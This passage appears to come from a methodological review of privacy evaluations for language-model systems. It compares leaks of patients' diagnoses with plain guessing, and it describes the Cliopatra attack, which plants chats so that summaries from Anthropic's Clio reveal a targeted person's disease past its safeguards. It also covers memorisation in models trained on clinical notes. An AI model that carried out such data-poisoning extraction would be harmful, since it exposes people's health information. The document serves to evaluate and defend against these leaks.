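Annamalai and colleagues raised their baseline from 22% to 36% by adding one solved case per disease to the prompt, without changing the model. An adversary can try several prompts, ask several models and take the most frequent answer, or look up disease rates first. A single plain prompt therefore understates what an adversary can guess, and 36% may also be too low. Zhu and colleagues' text classifier, trained on the hospital's other cases, beat their small language models by about 10 points on the same details.

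Some of the 14 points may be specific to the simulator. Giving the model one example of each of 47 diseases suggests that they are all about equally common, which is roughly what the simulator assumes. The same examples might mislead the model on real patients. An evaluator could test this by choosing examples at random from held-out patients, so that common diseases appear more often.

The list of diseases in the prompt also helps the model. Annamalai and colleagues gave the adversary the list for ease of evaluation, and their attack used it to search the summaries, so the comparison is fair. But to estimate what a curious colleague could do, an evaluator should rerun the test without the list, or add "no disease" to the list and include healthy people.

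### Do models know who gets which disease?

A language model can guess diagnoses well only if it has a roughly accurate estimate of how common each disease is. Zack, Lehman and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the potential of GPT-4 to perpetuate racial and gender biases*, had GPT-4 write 1,000 short patient descriptions for each of 18 diagnoses and compared the patients with US figures. The model exaggerated real differences between groups. Sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease that often affects the lungs, is more common in Black people and in women, but 97% of GPT-4's sarcoidosis patients were Black and 81% were Black women. Women made up 96% of its multiple sclerosis patients. For COVID-19 and colon cancer, which affect both sexes about equally, it wrote mostly about men. Telling it to consider how common the disease is in each group made little difference, and telling it to avoid bias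 produced too many women and Black patients for every disease.

These descriptions probably make GPT-4's knowledge look worse than it was. A writer asked to describe one sarcoidosis patient may choose a typical one every time without believing that all patients are like that. The descriptions also start from the disease and supply the person, whereas a guess starts from the person.

Zack and colleagues' test of diagnosis is more relevant. They changed only the patient's race or sex in 19 teaching cases, and in seven of them the change significantly affected how high GPT-4 ranked the right diagnosis. One case was a sexually active teenager with a sore throat caused by infectious mononucleosis. GPT-4 ranked mononucleosis first for every White patient, but for only 84% of Black men and 64% of Hispanic and Asian men. For the rest, it ranked gonorrhoea of the throat first.

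*Generative pre-trained transformer reinforces historical gender bias in diagnosing women's cardiovascular symptoms* (Krieger, Hameed and colleagues, 2025) repeated the first test on 15 heart and circulation conditions. GPT-4 wrote too many male patients for 14 of them, by 30 percentage points on average. GPT-4o, a newer model, did so for 11, by 19 points, and wrote too many women for the other four. About 61% of real heart attack patients are men, but 93% of GPT-4o's were. Krieger and colleagues also swapped the patient's sex in 50 real hospital notes. GPT-4o's accuracy changed significantly for 11 of them, usually to the woman's disadvantage, but most of the shifts were small. The notes held much more evidence than the patient's sex, while a guesser who knows only age, sex and one symptom has little to outweigh a stereotype.

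Later work finds similar distortions:

- *Evaluation and Bias Analysis of Large Language Models* covered health records that seven models wrote for 20 diseases. All seven got the racial mix wrong to some degree, and the larger models often assigned a disease overwhelmingly to one sex.
- *Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning* (2026) used unpublished cases from 44 specialties. Models assigned nearly all the psychiatric cases to women, although many real patients are men.
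- *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations* (2026) had four models answer a depression questionnaire, scored from 0 to 24, as people from various groups. In every group with national survey data for comparison, the models' scores were 2.8 to 5.5 points too high.

One possible cause is the text that models learn from. *Seeds of Stereotypes* (2024) counted disease names in online text and found a word for race within 100 words of only about 8% of them. A model may therefore learn how race relates to disease from the small share of text that mentions both, which is unlikely to be representative.

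Plečko and colleagues tested the rates directly, by asking for the probability that a person with certain details has a certain condition or habit. Their score for a yes-or-no question is

score = 100 × (1 − *D*(model) / *D*(know-nothing))

*D* is the average gap between the stated probability and the real rate. The know-nothing answer is either 50% or 0% for everyone (100% instead of 0% if most people have the condition), whichever is closer to the truth. Negative scores count as 0.

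Suppose a condition affects 10% of younger people and 30% of older people, and the two groups are the same size. Guessing 0% for everyone is off by 20 percentage points on average. Guessing 20% for everyone is off by 10 points and scores 50. A model that predicts 2% for the young and 46% for the old is off by 12 points and scores 40, even though it correctly predicts a higher rate for older people.

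The best open models averaged 41 on questions with one detail and 33 on questions with several. On the questions that Plečko and colleagues also put to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, a baseline that used only the overall average scored 46. They write that making this baseline the zero point would bring every model's score close to 0. Letting GPT-4.1 search the web did not help on 11 questions where it had scored 0. All these models are well behind the best of late 2026, and stronger ones may do better.

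But a low score doesn't show that a model guesses badly. In the example, all three sets of probabilities lead to the answer "no" for everyone, which is right 80% of the time. Distorted rates lower a baseline only when they make the model rank the wrong disease first, which will happen more often for people who don't fit the stereotype. If a model hardly ever suggests sarcoidosis for White patients, almost every White patient with sarcoidosis whom an attack identifies will count towards the attack's gain, including some whom a better guesser would have identified. Evaluators can check for this by comparing the model's answers with a classifier's for each group.

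### Refusals and newer models

Some models decline to guess, and counting each refusal as a wrong answer makes the baseline too low. Suppose a model refuses for 30 of 100 people and is right for 22 of the other 70. Its success rate is 22%, but an adversary could try another model on the 30 refused cases. If that model were right equally often, the total would be about 31%. Annamalai and colleagues avoided this problem by telling Claude to always choose one disease.

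Refusal rates vary widely between models. In *Hearsay* (2026), researchers asked models to diagnose a medical image without supplying one, so the models had little more than the patient's age, race and sex. GPT-5.4 named a disease at least some of the time for each of the 36 combinations of image type and patient, Claude Opus 4.7 did so for only six, and Gemini 3.1 Pro rarely did for any. Refusing is the right response to a missing image, but a model that refuses can't provide a baseline guess.

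A few personal details can also make a model answer when it would otherwise refuse. When asked about a missing skin photograph, Claude never named a disease if the prompt gave no patient details, but it named one 94% of the time if the prompt said the patient was a 65-year-old white man.

GPT-5.4's answers also resembled the stereotypes in the older tests. It mostly named sarcoidosis for a missing chest X-ray of a 32-year-old Black man or woman. It named meningioma, a usually benign tumour, in 98% of its answers about missing brain scans of older women. Meningioma is more common in women than in men, but far fewer than 98% of older women who have a brain scan have one.

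A newer model is not always a better baseline. *Unmasking and Quantifying Racial Bias of Large Language Models* reported that GPT-4 gave no clear prediction about hospital stays in 38% of cases, compared with 19% for GPT-3.5. GPT-4 also scored lower at predicting which patients had died, 31% against 59%, partly because it was more cautious and answered less often. Evaluators should test several models, old and new, and repeat the test when stronger ones appear, because a baseline from 2025 may be too low for an adversary in 2027.

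### Secrets drawn at random

An evaluator can avoid this problem by drawing the secret at random, independently of everything else about the person. Medical knowledge then doesn't help with guessing, and the evaluator knows exactly how well anyone could guess.

Annamalai and colleagues did this with 100 invented requests for coding help. Each one asked an AI assistant to build an app for a named company and included an API key (a password that programs use) made of 24 random letters and digits. The adversary knew the type of app and the company's name. It planted its own chats in a copy of the system that summarises conversations, so that the summaries would reveal the key. It recovered the key from 56 of the 100 chats. With 36 possible characters in each position, there are about 2 × 10³⁷ possible keys, so the chance of guessing one at random is practically zero.

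In the other 44 chats, the system had already dropped the key in its first step, which writes a short description of each chat. The attack therefore found every key that survived that step. This is very strong evidence that the system can leak, because better guessing could not explain even one of the 56 keys found.

The 56% is a poor estimate of how often the system leaks diagnoses. Every request told the assistant to keep the key exactly as written, which probably helped the key stay in the summary, and patients don't ask for that with their illnesses. A diagnosis, unlike a key, can also leak in part. For example, a summary that mentions an inhaler makes asthma much more likely without naming it. Finally, using a random secret leaves out the risk from ordinary guessing, which may be most of the risk a patient faces from a colleague.

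A more tightly controlled test, which Annamalai and colleagues mention, would give each simulated patient a disease picked at random from the 47, whatever their age, sex and symptoms. The baseline would then be exactly 1 in 47, or about 2.1%, and a guesser would get seven or more of 100 patients right by luck in fewer than 1 test in 100. Even a small test could therefore detect a modest leak. But some of the chats would be implausible, and the test would miss the danger that an adversary could work out a disease from a leaked symptom, because the symptoms would no longer be related to the disease.

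### A procedure for evaluators

1. Write down what the guesser knows: the public details, the list of possible diseases if there is one, and any similar records. Give the attack the same information.
2. Split the people into a group for developing the baseline and a group for testing it. A prompt picked because it did best on the test group will look better than it is.
3. If the patients are simulated, generate many more of them and compute the best possible guess. Report it as a ceiling, and don't apply it to real people.
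4. If the patients are real, build several baselines on the development group: the commonest condition, survey rates where they exist, a classifier, and at least two language models, each with several prompts, with and without examples. Take the strongest one that the assumed guesser could really have used.
5. Require an answer for everyone. Where a model refuses, use the next best guesser's answer, and report how often this happened.
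6. Run the attack on the test group. If it falls back on guessing when it finds nothing, let it fall back on the strongest baseline.
7. Compare the two on the same people. Count those whom only the attack got right and those whom only the guesser got right. If the numbers are 20 and 5 out of 100, the gain is 15 points. For success rates near 30%, a margin of error of 5 points either way takes about 320 people.
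8. If the attack skips some people, also compare its precision with the guesser's on the people it answered for, and with the guesser's on an equal number of its own surest cases.
9. Add a control run or a non-member baseline to check that the gain comes from the person's own data.
10. Repeat the attack with random secrets. If it recovers any that guessing could not, the system leaks, even if its average gain on diagnoses is close to zero.

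## Comparing a leak from chat summaries with a guess

Anthropic uses Clio to see what people use its AI assistant for without anyone reading their chats (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, *Clio*, 2024). A language model writes a short description of each chat, such as its topic. Software then groups chats with similar descriptions, and a model writes a title and brief summary for each group. Analysts see only the titles, summaries and group sizes, which they can browse from broad categories to narrow ones. When Anthropic ran Clio on a million chats, it produced thousands of groups, from web development to dream interpretation.

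Four safeguards should keep individuals out of the results. The models have instructions to leave private information out of the chat descriptions and, later, the group summaries. Clio drops any group with too few chats or accounts, and a model then reads every summary and removes groups that still contain private information. Tamkin and colleagues thought it would be hard to apply formal guarantees such as differential privacy to free text, so they tested the safeguards by experiment instead. They found no private information in the group summaries made from 5,000 chats. Anthropic has since renamed the tool Anthropic Insights, and its *Enabling independent research* reports that three outside institutions have run studies with it.

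Annamalai and colleagues designed an attack, Cliopatra, to test whether an outsider could defeat these safeguards. The outsider knows a person's age, sex and one symptom, and adds chats to the pool so that a group summary reveals that person's disease. Annamalai and colleagues ran the attack on their own copy of Clio, once for each of 100 invented patients, mixing each patient's chat with 1,000 real chats from a public collection. They built the copy with Qwen, Gemma, LLaMA and Claude models in turn.

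### Separating the leak from the guess

If no summary gives the answer, the attack uses a language model's guess from age, sex and symptom, so its success rate includes both leaked and guessed answers. The guess alone is right for 22 of the 100 patients. In the table, coverage counts only the patients for whom the attack found an answer in a summary, and the next two columns compare the attack with the guess on those patients.

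| Models running the system | Guess, all patients | Attack with fallback, all patients | Coverage | Attack's precision, covered patients | Guess's precision, covered patients | Gain over baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 22% | 71% | 65% | 98% | about 22% | 49 points |
| Gemma | 22% | 37% | 19% | 100% | 16% | 15 points |
| LLaMA | 22% | 37% | 20% | 100% | 20% | 15 points |
| Claude | 22% | 34% | 17% | 100% | 24% | 12 points |

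The gain depends on three of these numbers. Suppose the attack finds an answer for a share *c* of people and is right about a share *p* of them. The guesser would be right about a share *b* of the same people, and about a share *r* of everyone else. Then

baseline success rate = *c* × *b* + (1 − *c*) × *r*

attack's success rate = *c* × *p* + (1 − *c*) × *r*

The last terms are the same because the attack just repeats the guess for people whose disease it cannot find in the summaries. Subtracting the first line from the second leaves

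gain = *c* × (*p* − *b*)

For Claude, that is 0.17 × (1 − 0.235), or 13 points. The measured gain is 12 points, and the formula also overestimates the gain by one point for Gemma and LLaMA. One point is one patient, and a language model can answer the same question differently if asked again.

About half of Claude's 34 correct answers were guesses made when the attack found nothing. The attack extracted the other 17 from the summaries, but the guesser would have gotten about four of those right anyway, so the leak made the difference for about 13 patients. With Qwen, by contrast, 64 of the 71 correct answers came from the summaries.

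The diseases that leaked were no easier to guess than those of patients overall. The guesser was correct for 16% to 24% of the patients whose diseases leaked, compared with 22% of all patients. If the attack had mostly exposed obvious cases, its gain over guessing would be much smaller than its coverage suggests.

The first safeguard limits how many diseases the attack can find. Annamalai and colleagues checked the short descriptions that the models wrote of the 100 patients' chats. The instructions said to leave out private information, but the disease still appeared in 73 of Qwen's descriptions, 39 of Gemma's, 51 of LLaMA's and 49 of Claude's. The attack found 17 of the 49 diseases in Claude's descriptions. The later steps hid the other 32 from this attack, but a better one might find them.

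The main test left out Clio's last safeguard, a model that checks the finished summaries. Annamalai and colleagues tested it separately on 163 group summaries from which the attack had extracted a disease. It scored none of them low enough for removal and gave more than half the best possible score. The model's reasons were that the summaries contained no names, that age and sex are common knowledge and that the conditions were generic. Those observations are accurate, but a generic summary can still reveal a person's disease to a reader who already knows that person's age, sex and symptom.

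### Why the same work has headlines of 39% and 65%

An earlier version of the paper reported that the attack extracted the patient's medical history in 39% of cases. The October 2026 version reports that it works for up to 65% of medical chats, with nearly 100% precision. The attack did not become more powerful between versions. The 39% figure is for Claude and includes lucky guesses, while the 65% figure is for Qwen and excludes them.

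| What counts as a success | Claude | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Searching the summaries for disease names, then guessing for the rest | 34% | 71% |
| Having a language model read the summaries, and guess if they do not help | 39% | 81% |
| Only the patients for whom the search found an answer | 17% | 65% |

The scoring method behind the 39% would have given Qwen a headline figure of 81%, and the method behind the 65% would have given Claude 17%. The second row is higher than the first because a language model can use partial clues, such as a paraphrased disease name or another symptom, that a search for exact names misses. The model's answers aren't marked as read or guessed, so the formula can't separate the two.

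The later version compares its 65% with the 22% baseline, which is unfair because the baseline guesser had to answer for all 100 patients, while the attack gave no answer for 35 of them. The same comparison for Claude would be 17% against 22%, making the attack look worse than a guess. The fair comparison for Qwen is 98% against about 22% on the same 65 patients, or 71% against 22% on all 100.

The Claude result is 17%, 34% or 100%, depending on whether abstentions are counted as wrong answers, replaced with guesses or excluded. In *Residual Attribute Leakage Is an Interface*, Duong, Shin and colleagues (2026) compared ways of editing text to hide personal attributes. For one model that sometimes declined to answer, whether one editing method was measurably more private than another depended on how its refusals were counted. They recommend stating the rule and reporting the result both ways.

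*SoK* (2026), a survey of privacy attacks, says that when an attack chooses its targets, researchers should also report coverage, the selection rule, and whether a real attacker would have the information needed to apply the rule. In Cliopatra, the attacker would have this information. The outsider looks for a summary that names a disease and fits the details they already know, which doesn't require knowing the true diagnosis.

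### A better guess shrinks the gain

Annamalai and colleagues also ran the attack with the guesser that had worked examples and scored 36%. They argue that the attack improves along with the guess it falls back on, so its advantage over the baseline stays constant, but their own numbers don't support this.

| | Qwen | Gemma | LLaMA | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack's success rate, baseline 22% | 71% | 37% | 37% | 34% |
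| Attack's success rate, baseline 36% | 77% | 47% | 48% | 44% |
| Gain, baseline 22% | 49 points | 15 points | 15 points | 12 points |
| Gain, baseline 36% | 41 points | 11 points | 12 points | 8 points |
| Fall in the gain | 8 points | 4 points | 3 points | 4 points |
| Fall that the formula predicts | 9 points | 3 points | 3 points | 2 points |

The baseline rose by 14 points and the attack by only 6 to 11, because a better guess helps the baseline with everyone but helps the attack only with people whose disease it didn't find. In the formula, raising *b* lowers the gain by the increase in *b* times the coverage. The last row assumes that the examples helped as much with the covered patients as with the others, which gives a drop in the gain of 0.65 × 14 points for Qwen and 0.17 × 14 points for Claude.

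Qwen's gain fell by the most points, but that was only a sixth of its gain, while Claude lost a third. These proportions are uncertain because Claude's fall from 12 to 8 is a difference of only four patients. The direction is certain because the gain must fall whenever the guesser improves on the covered people and the attack's answers about them stay the same.

Annamalai and colleagues have a stronger case when they say that answers with perfect precision will always beat a statistical guess. The gain reaches zero only if the guesser is also right about every covered person, which is hardly possible from one symptom. If the best possible guesser were right about half of Claude's 17 covered patients, the gain would still be 8 or 9 points.

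Giving the outsider more knowledge can also raise an attack's success rate without adding much to its gain over the guesser. In another test, on new patients, the outsider knew five symptoms instead of one. The attack's success rate against Claude rose from 34% to 63%, but the guesser's rose from 22% to 50%, so the gain only went from 12 points to 13. For Qwen, the success rate rose from 71% to 93% while the gain fell from 49 points to 43. The extra symptoms did help the attack find more people. The October version lists 26 confident answers for Claude with five symptoms, up from 17. But each of those answers added less to the gain because the guesser would already have been right about half the time, which gives 0.26 × 0.5, or 13 points.

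### How much 100 patients can show

The attack and the guesser were tested on the same 100 patients and gave the same answers for most of them, so only the patients on whom they disagreed matter for the comparison. In the Claude test, there were about 13 such patients, and the attack was right about all of them. If the two methods were equally good, this would be as unlikely as 13 heads in a row, or about 1 in 8,000. The margin of error for the paired comparison is about 7 points, so the true gain is probably between 6 and 20 points. If the methods had been tested on different groups of 100 people, the margin would have been about 12 points, and a measured gain of 12 points could have been due to chance.

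Perfect precision is harder to establish. Claude's 17 correct answers out of 17 show only that its true precision is probably above about 80%. Qwen's 64 out of 65 put its precision probably above about 92%. This uncertainty has little effect on the gain, because a precision of 80% would lower Claude's gain from 13 points to about 10. It matters more to an attacker who intends to act on each answer, or to a person wrongly identified as having an illness.

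The baseline on the covered patients is also uncertain. Four correct guesses out of 17 are compatible with a true rate from 7% to 50%. The rate for all 100 patients is a steadier estimate, provided the covered patients' diagnoses are no easier to guess than the others'.

The test also doesn't let the guesser choose the cases it is most confident about. For Qwen, letting it choose wouldn't change the conclusion. The guesser had only 22 correct answers, so even if it ranked its cases perfectly, its top 65 would include 43 wrong ones, for a precision of 34%. With 36 correct answers, the limit would be 55%. Both are far below 98%. For Claude, the guesser had 22 correct answers, so its top 17 cases could in principle all be correct. A model is very unlikely to pick them out that well from one symptom each, but the published figures don't rule it out.

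The attack was much weaker when the system analysed more chats. With five known symptoms and Claude models, its success rate was 63% with 1,000 chats, 54% with 10,000 and 52% with 100,000. The baseline was 50% in each case, so the attack's advantage fell from 13 percentage points to 4 and then to 2. At the largest size, the attack still found the disease in two chats. If Annamalai and colleagues tested 100 patients here too, that is 2%, with a plausible range from about 0.2% to 7%.

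This 2% is a share of the people an attacker deliberately targeted, so it does not mean that 2,000 of 100,000 users had their illnesses exposed. It is also weak evidence of what would happen with a million chats. If the true rate were 1 in 1,000, a test on 100 targets would most likely find nobody.

The difference between success rates of 52% and 50% proves nothing, because two extra correct answers could easily be luck. The stronger evidence is that the attack found two summaries that stated the patients' diseases. For a leak this rare, reporting how many people were exposed and what the summaries revealed is better than reporting the gain in success rate.

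### Judging by the average or by the worst affected

Annamalai and colleagues argue that even a handful of successful extractions is a serious breach, because researchers have traditionally judged privacy by the worst case. The average gain for Claude is about 13 points, but it comes from 17 patients for whom the outsider went from a guess with about a 1 in 4 chance of being right to near certainty, while the outsider learned nothing useful about the other 83.

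Attacks commonly identify only a few people, but with high confidence. Francis and Wagner mention an attack on a dataset from online courses that identified 3 of 135 targets with high confidence. They point out that such attackers often can't tell who is vulnerable until they see the results of the attack. In their own experiments on a moderately protected dataset, taking coverage into account changed the verdict from safe to at risk for more than a quarter of the attacks.

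*On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation* (2026) also recommends concentrating on the most vulnerable records, since an average understates their risk, but notes that reliable estimates for single records can take an infeasible amount of computing. Cliopatra has a similar problem. Annamalai and colleagues' main test gives one result per patient for each system, so it can't show whether the same 17 people would be exposed every time or whether everyone has roughly a 17% chance. If certain people are always exposed, for example because their descriptions are unusually detailed, the company could look for them and leave them out, but if anyone can be exposed by chance, it would have to change the system.

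*A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data* (2025) leaves open whether to report the highest risk of any record, the average risk, or the number of records above some threshold. It also warns against testing only the records that look vulnerable, because they may not be the ones at greatest risk. For chat summaries, the number above a threshold seems the most useful of the three. "Seventeen of 100 targets exposed with near certainty" is more informative than an average gain of 13 points, and it does not depend on how good the guesser was at the other 83.

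The worst case also depends on whether anyone would carry out the attack, which Anthropic thinks is unlikely. Its *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) says that planting chats to expose someone could work, but that the effort would be "far out of proportion to the reward". The attacker would not know when a study was collecting chats or what its researchers were asking. The planted chats would also have to be picked in a random sample from a very large volume, and staff review the summaries by hand before release. Anthropic's studies each sampled about 250,000 chats, while Annamalai and colleagues' main test used 1,000 and had no human reviewer. The outside audit that Anthropic commissioned did not settle the matter because the auditors worked from summaries of chats that Anthropic had already collected.

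Both sides may be right, because Anthropic's argument is about how often someone would try, while the experiment tests what happens when someone does. For most people, a curious colleague guessing with a chatbot is a much more likely threat than a leak, and guessing takes almost no effort. Someone with a determined enemy has more reason to worry about the leak, because it can turn a suspicion into something the enemy can rely on.

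Desfontaines, a specialist in differential privacy, takes a position between the two in *Research highlight*. He criticises Tamkin and colleagues for missing this type of attack, since the weakness of minimum group sizes against planted data had been known for decades. But he also says that Clio may not need differential privacy in practice, partly because Anthropic wasn't sharing the results publicly and analysed only a sample of chats. The first reason is weaker now that Anthropic has published the group descriptions from the three outside studies. His main complaint is that the company presented the design as private in itself, without explaining which of these outside conditions its safety depended on.

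### The differentially private alternative

A system can instead limit by design how much any single chat affects the published results. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, built one at Google that does the same job as Clio with a differential privacy guarantee. It works in four steps:

1. A model summarises each chat, and software turns the summary into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
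2. A clustering method with added noise chooses the centres of the groups, and each chat joins the nearest one.
3. The system adds noise to the group sizes and drops groups that seem too small. In each remaining group, a model picks up to five keywords per chat from a fixed list, and the system adds noise to the count of each keyword.
4. A model writes the group's description from its most frequent keywords, without seeing any chats.

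Clio's privacy depends on models following their instructions, but in step 4 of Urania the model sees only the keywords, so it could not reveal a detail from a chat even if it ignored its instructions. Urania's guarantee covers each step that uses the chats, and the total ε is the sum of the ε values for those steps. The guarantee also allows a very small probability of failure, δ.

Annamalai and colleagues tested the attack on a deliberately weak version of Urania, in which the keyword list included every disease a patient might have. An ordinary list of about 200 general keywords would probably contain few of these diseases. The researchers set δ to 1 in 100,000 and tried two values of ε. The table shows the attack's precision when it guessed only when a summary gave an answer.

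| Models running the system | Copy of Clio | Urania, ε = 50 | Urania, ε = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 100% | 100% | 51% |
| Gemma | 100% | 71% | 15% |
| LLaMA | 100% | 58% | 35% |
| Claude | 100% | 65% | 48% |

The outsider apparently knew five symptoms in this test, so a plain guess would have been right about half the time. At ε = 25, using the summaries was no better than guessing, and often worse. The noise sometimes puts a disease in a summary when nobody in the group has it, and the attacker can't tell these false answers from true ones. In an earlier version of the paper, which counted the fallback guesses, the attack's success rate at ε = 25 was between 44% and 48%, against a baseline of 50%. The formula gives a negative gain because *p* is lower than *b*, so a sensible attacker would ignore the summaries.

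A low precision doesn't always mean the information is gone. Duong and colleagues tested an editing method that swapped every word indicating a patient's sex for its opposite. It misled a model about 74% of the patients, so it looked very private. When they told the model about the swap, the average probability it gave to the right answer rose from 25% to 77%. Urania's errors, in contrast, are random, so even an attacker who knows how the system works can't reverse them.

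At ε = 50, the protection is uneven across models. In the earlier version, the gain was 33 points for Qwen (43 on the copy of Clio), 6 for Gemma (21), 3 for LLaMA (10) and 3 for Claude (13).

The formal guarantee gives almost no protection at these settings. At ε = 25, one person's chat can change the probability of an output by a factor of up to about 72 billion, which could take an observer from near ignorance to near certainty. The attack failed because the noise happened to be enough to stop it, but a different attack could do better without breaking the guarantee. Annamalai and colleagues say that such values probably give inadequate worst-case protection, and that they chose them mainly for comparison with Clio's final check.

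Smaller values of ε make the summaries less complete. Liu and colleagues ran Urania and a simplified copy of Clio on a large public collection of chats and measured how many of the copy's topics also appeared in Urania's summaries. Each total below is the sum of the parts of ε that they report for that setting.

| Total ε | Topics preserved |
|---|---|
| No privacy protection | 91% |
| about 17 | 72% |
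| about 14 | 46% |
| about 8 | 27% |
| about 5 | 8% |

The number of groups fell from about 3,700 at the weakest protection to 300 at the strongest. Descriptions also became vaguer. For example, a chat in which someone asked whether the assistant spoke Russian was grouped under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology". Model judges still preferred Urania's summaries to the copy's in 62% to 70% of comparisons, perhaps because a broad description is seldom wrong. When the judges scored the summaries separately, both kinds averaged below 1.4 out of 5.

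Liu and colleagues also ran a small leakage test, with one sensitive health chat among 99 others. A detector that used the summaries to predict whether the health chat was in the data scored an area under the curve of 0.53 on Urania and 0.58 on the copy of Clio, where random guessing scores 0.50. With 200 runs per system, the margin of error is about 0.08, so the test can't show whether the two systems differ, or show clearly that the copy leaks at all. Cliopatra is a much more demanding test because it targets a particular person and uses what the attacker already knows.

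*How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM* (2026) describes a study in which Google used Urania on real chats to learn what people ask its image generator to make. Urania's privacy guarantee, as Liu and colleagues built it, covers one conversation, not one person. The total ε for someone who discusses an illness in ten chats could therefore be 50 instead of 5.

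## Tests on models trained on patient records

When a hospital trains a language model on its patients' notes, the model can memorise parts of them, and anyone with access to the model can then try to extract those parts. If the model names a patient's diagnosis, it may be repeating her record, or it may be guessing from her age, her sex and what it learned from thousands of similar patients.

### Early probes that lost to a list of common conditions

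Lehman, Jain and colleagues (2021) made an early attempt to tell the two apart in *Does BERT Pretrained on Clinical Notes Reveal Sensitive Data?* They trained BERT, a small language model from 2018 that fills in missing words, on notes from MIMIC-III, a public database of hospital records. The notes come without names, so they inserted invented ones and then tried to use the model to match each name to the patient's conditions.

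In the simplest test, the researchers gave the model a sentence with a patient's name and a blank for the condition, then ranked the possible conditions by how well each fitted. This ranking was worse than one that ignored the patient and listed conditions from most common to rarest. The researchers also trained classifiers on the model's internal representations. Classifiers given only the condition did as well as those also given the name, or better, so they had learned about conditions rather than patients. A test in which the model wrote text freely was inconclusive.

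Without the frequency list, some correct answers would have looked like leaks. But the probes were simple, and current models are much larger and write fluently, so the result is weak evidence about them.

### Matched patients inside and outside the training data

The most informative test of a modern model is by Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026), in *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*. They further trained Qwen3.5-9B, an open model with about 9 billion parameters, on 378,035 notes from 26,948 patients of 192 small family practices across the United States. The notes still contained the patients' names. Every patient's notes included at least one of six sensitive diagnoses: depression, anxiety, post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), bipolar disorder, HIV or an abortion.

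They then gave the model some facts about a target patient and had it write a clinical note. They used GPT-5 to judge whether the note described the patient as having a particular condition. The researchers left out any medicines that treat the condition, since these could reveal the diagnosis.

For each diagnosis they chose 400 patients in four groups:

| | Has the diagnosis | Does not have it |
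|---|---|---|
| Notes in the training data | 100 | 100 |
| Notes not in the training data | 100 | 100 |

The groups were matched on age, sex and number of notes, so age and sex do not help a model guess who has the diagnosis. If the model does better on the training patients than on people whose records were not used in training, it has probably memorised something about the training patients.

The score is the area under the curve, or AUROC, which Kosinski and colleagues also used for Facebook Likes. The methods here answer only yes or no, so the AUROC is the average of the share of people with the condition who get a yes and the share of people without it who get a no. Giving everyone the same answer scores 0.5, no better than chance. The table shows the average score over the six diagnoses.

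| What the attacker knows | Training patients | Outsiders | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age, sex, marital status, occupation, number of children | 0.528 | 0.528 | 0.000 |
| The same, plus name | 0.568 | 0.548 | 0.020 |
| The same, plus name and some medicines | 0.593 | 0.569 | 0.024 |
| Name, date of birth, date of last visit, doctor, location of practice | 0.739 | 0.516 | 0.223 |

With public details only, the model was close to chance and did no better on its training patients than on strangers. The appointment details in the last row are the kind found in an appointment reminder, so a relative or billing clerk could have them. Adding them raised the area to 0.91 for abortion and 0.82 for HIV among training patients. Among strangers, the area was about 0.62 and 0.50, so general medical knowledge cannot account for most of the increase.

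When given the appointment details, the model also copied at least one passage of 30 or more tokens (words or pieces of words) from the patient's own notes in 96% of its outputs. Those outputs drew on nearly three different notes on average. Not all of the copied text was revealing, since about 36% of it was standard wording, such as "negative for chest pain", and 45% of the copied passages also appeared in other patients' notes. Also giving the model the reason for the visit and the history of the illness raised the copied share of each output to 86%, but the average area fell slightly, to about 0.71.

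### How many patients the model exposed

Ronaghi and colleagues scored only the outputs that either attributed the condition to the patient or denied it. For HIV, they scored outputs for 62 of the 200 training patients. Readers can work out approximate counts for the test with appointment details from the published scores, precision figures and confidence intervals.

| Condition | Training patients with it, of 200 | Outputs scored (coverage) | Area | Labelled as having it | Correct (precision) | Share of patients with the condition exposed |
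|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | 101 | 76 (38%) | 0.91 | 59 | 58 (98%) | 57% |
| HIV | 91 | 62 (31%) | 0.82 | 31 | 31 (100%) | 34% |
| Bipolar disorder | 97 | 107 (54%) | 0.78 | 34 | 34 (100%) | 35% |
| PTSD | 86 | 79 (40%) | 0.68 | 24 | 18 (75%) | 21% |
| Anxiety | 105 | 116 (58%) | 0.67 | 49 | 37 (76%) | 35% |
| Depression | 94 | 152 (76%) | 0.58 | 33 | 22 (67%) | 23% |

The last column is the easiest to interpret. The model revealed the HIV status of about a third of the patients who had HIV, and it didn't wrongly attribute HIV to anyone. If the model's not answering counts as a "no", the area under the curve falls from 0.82 to 0.67 for HIV and from 0.91 to 0.78 for abortion. Those are still serious leaks, but 0.91 makes the attack seem more complete than it was.

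With only public details, the model's precision for HIV was 100% too, but that came from three outputs.

In a sample of 300 outputs, a human reader disagreed with 19 of GPT-5's 51 positive verdicts, mostly those based on symptoms alone. The researchers then checked every positive verdict of that kind and reversed 82% of them. They did not recheck the remaining verdicts based on more than symptoms, although 4 of the 33 in the sample were also wrong. They corrected the patients' own diagnoses in a similar way, so the number of patients with each condition is no longer exactly 100.

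### Limits of the design

The near-chance result of 0.528 for public details measures how much marital status, occupation and number of children help once age and sex are equal. An acquaintance might still guess a diagnosis, because they can use clues that the matching removes, such as knowing that a man has not had an abortion. The tests with simulated symptoms are a better guide to how well someone could guess a diagnosis.

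The prompts differed in layout as well as in the facts they contained. Those with public details gave them as a list followed by the words "patient note:", while those with appointment details used the layout that opens a real note in the training data. The layout may account for part of the jump from 0.59 to 0.74, because a model that has memorised a document is more likely to continue it when the prompt resembles its opening. The researchers also took only one output per patient. An attacker who knew only a name but imitated the layout, or who ran the prompt many times, might do better than the results in the table.

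Other choices probably made the leak larger than it would be at a careful hospital. The researchers trained the model on the notes for three passes and tested it after the third, although its predictions for held-out patients were best after the first and then got worse, a usual sign of memorising. Many hospitals would also remove names and dates before training, though the software for this misses some. The model was also a raw one that continues text, and training it further as a chat assistant might suppress the copying or make it easier to trigger.

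### What base rates do to precision

About half of the patients in each test had the condition, a far larger share than in an ordinary practice, and precision falls when a condition is rare. The table shows the results for 10,000 people if a hypothetical attack flagged 60% of those who have a condition and 2% of those who do not.

| | Half have the condition | 1% have the condition |
|---|---|---|
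| People with the condition | 5,000 | 100 |
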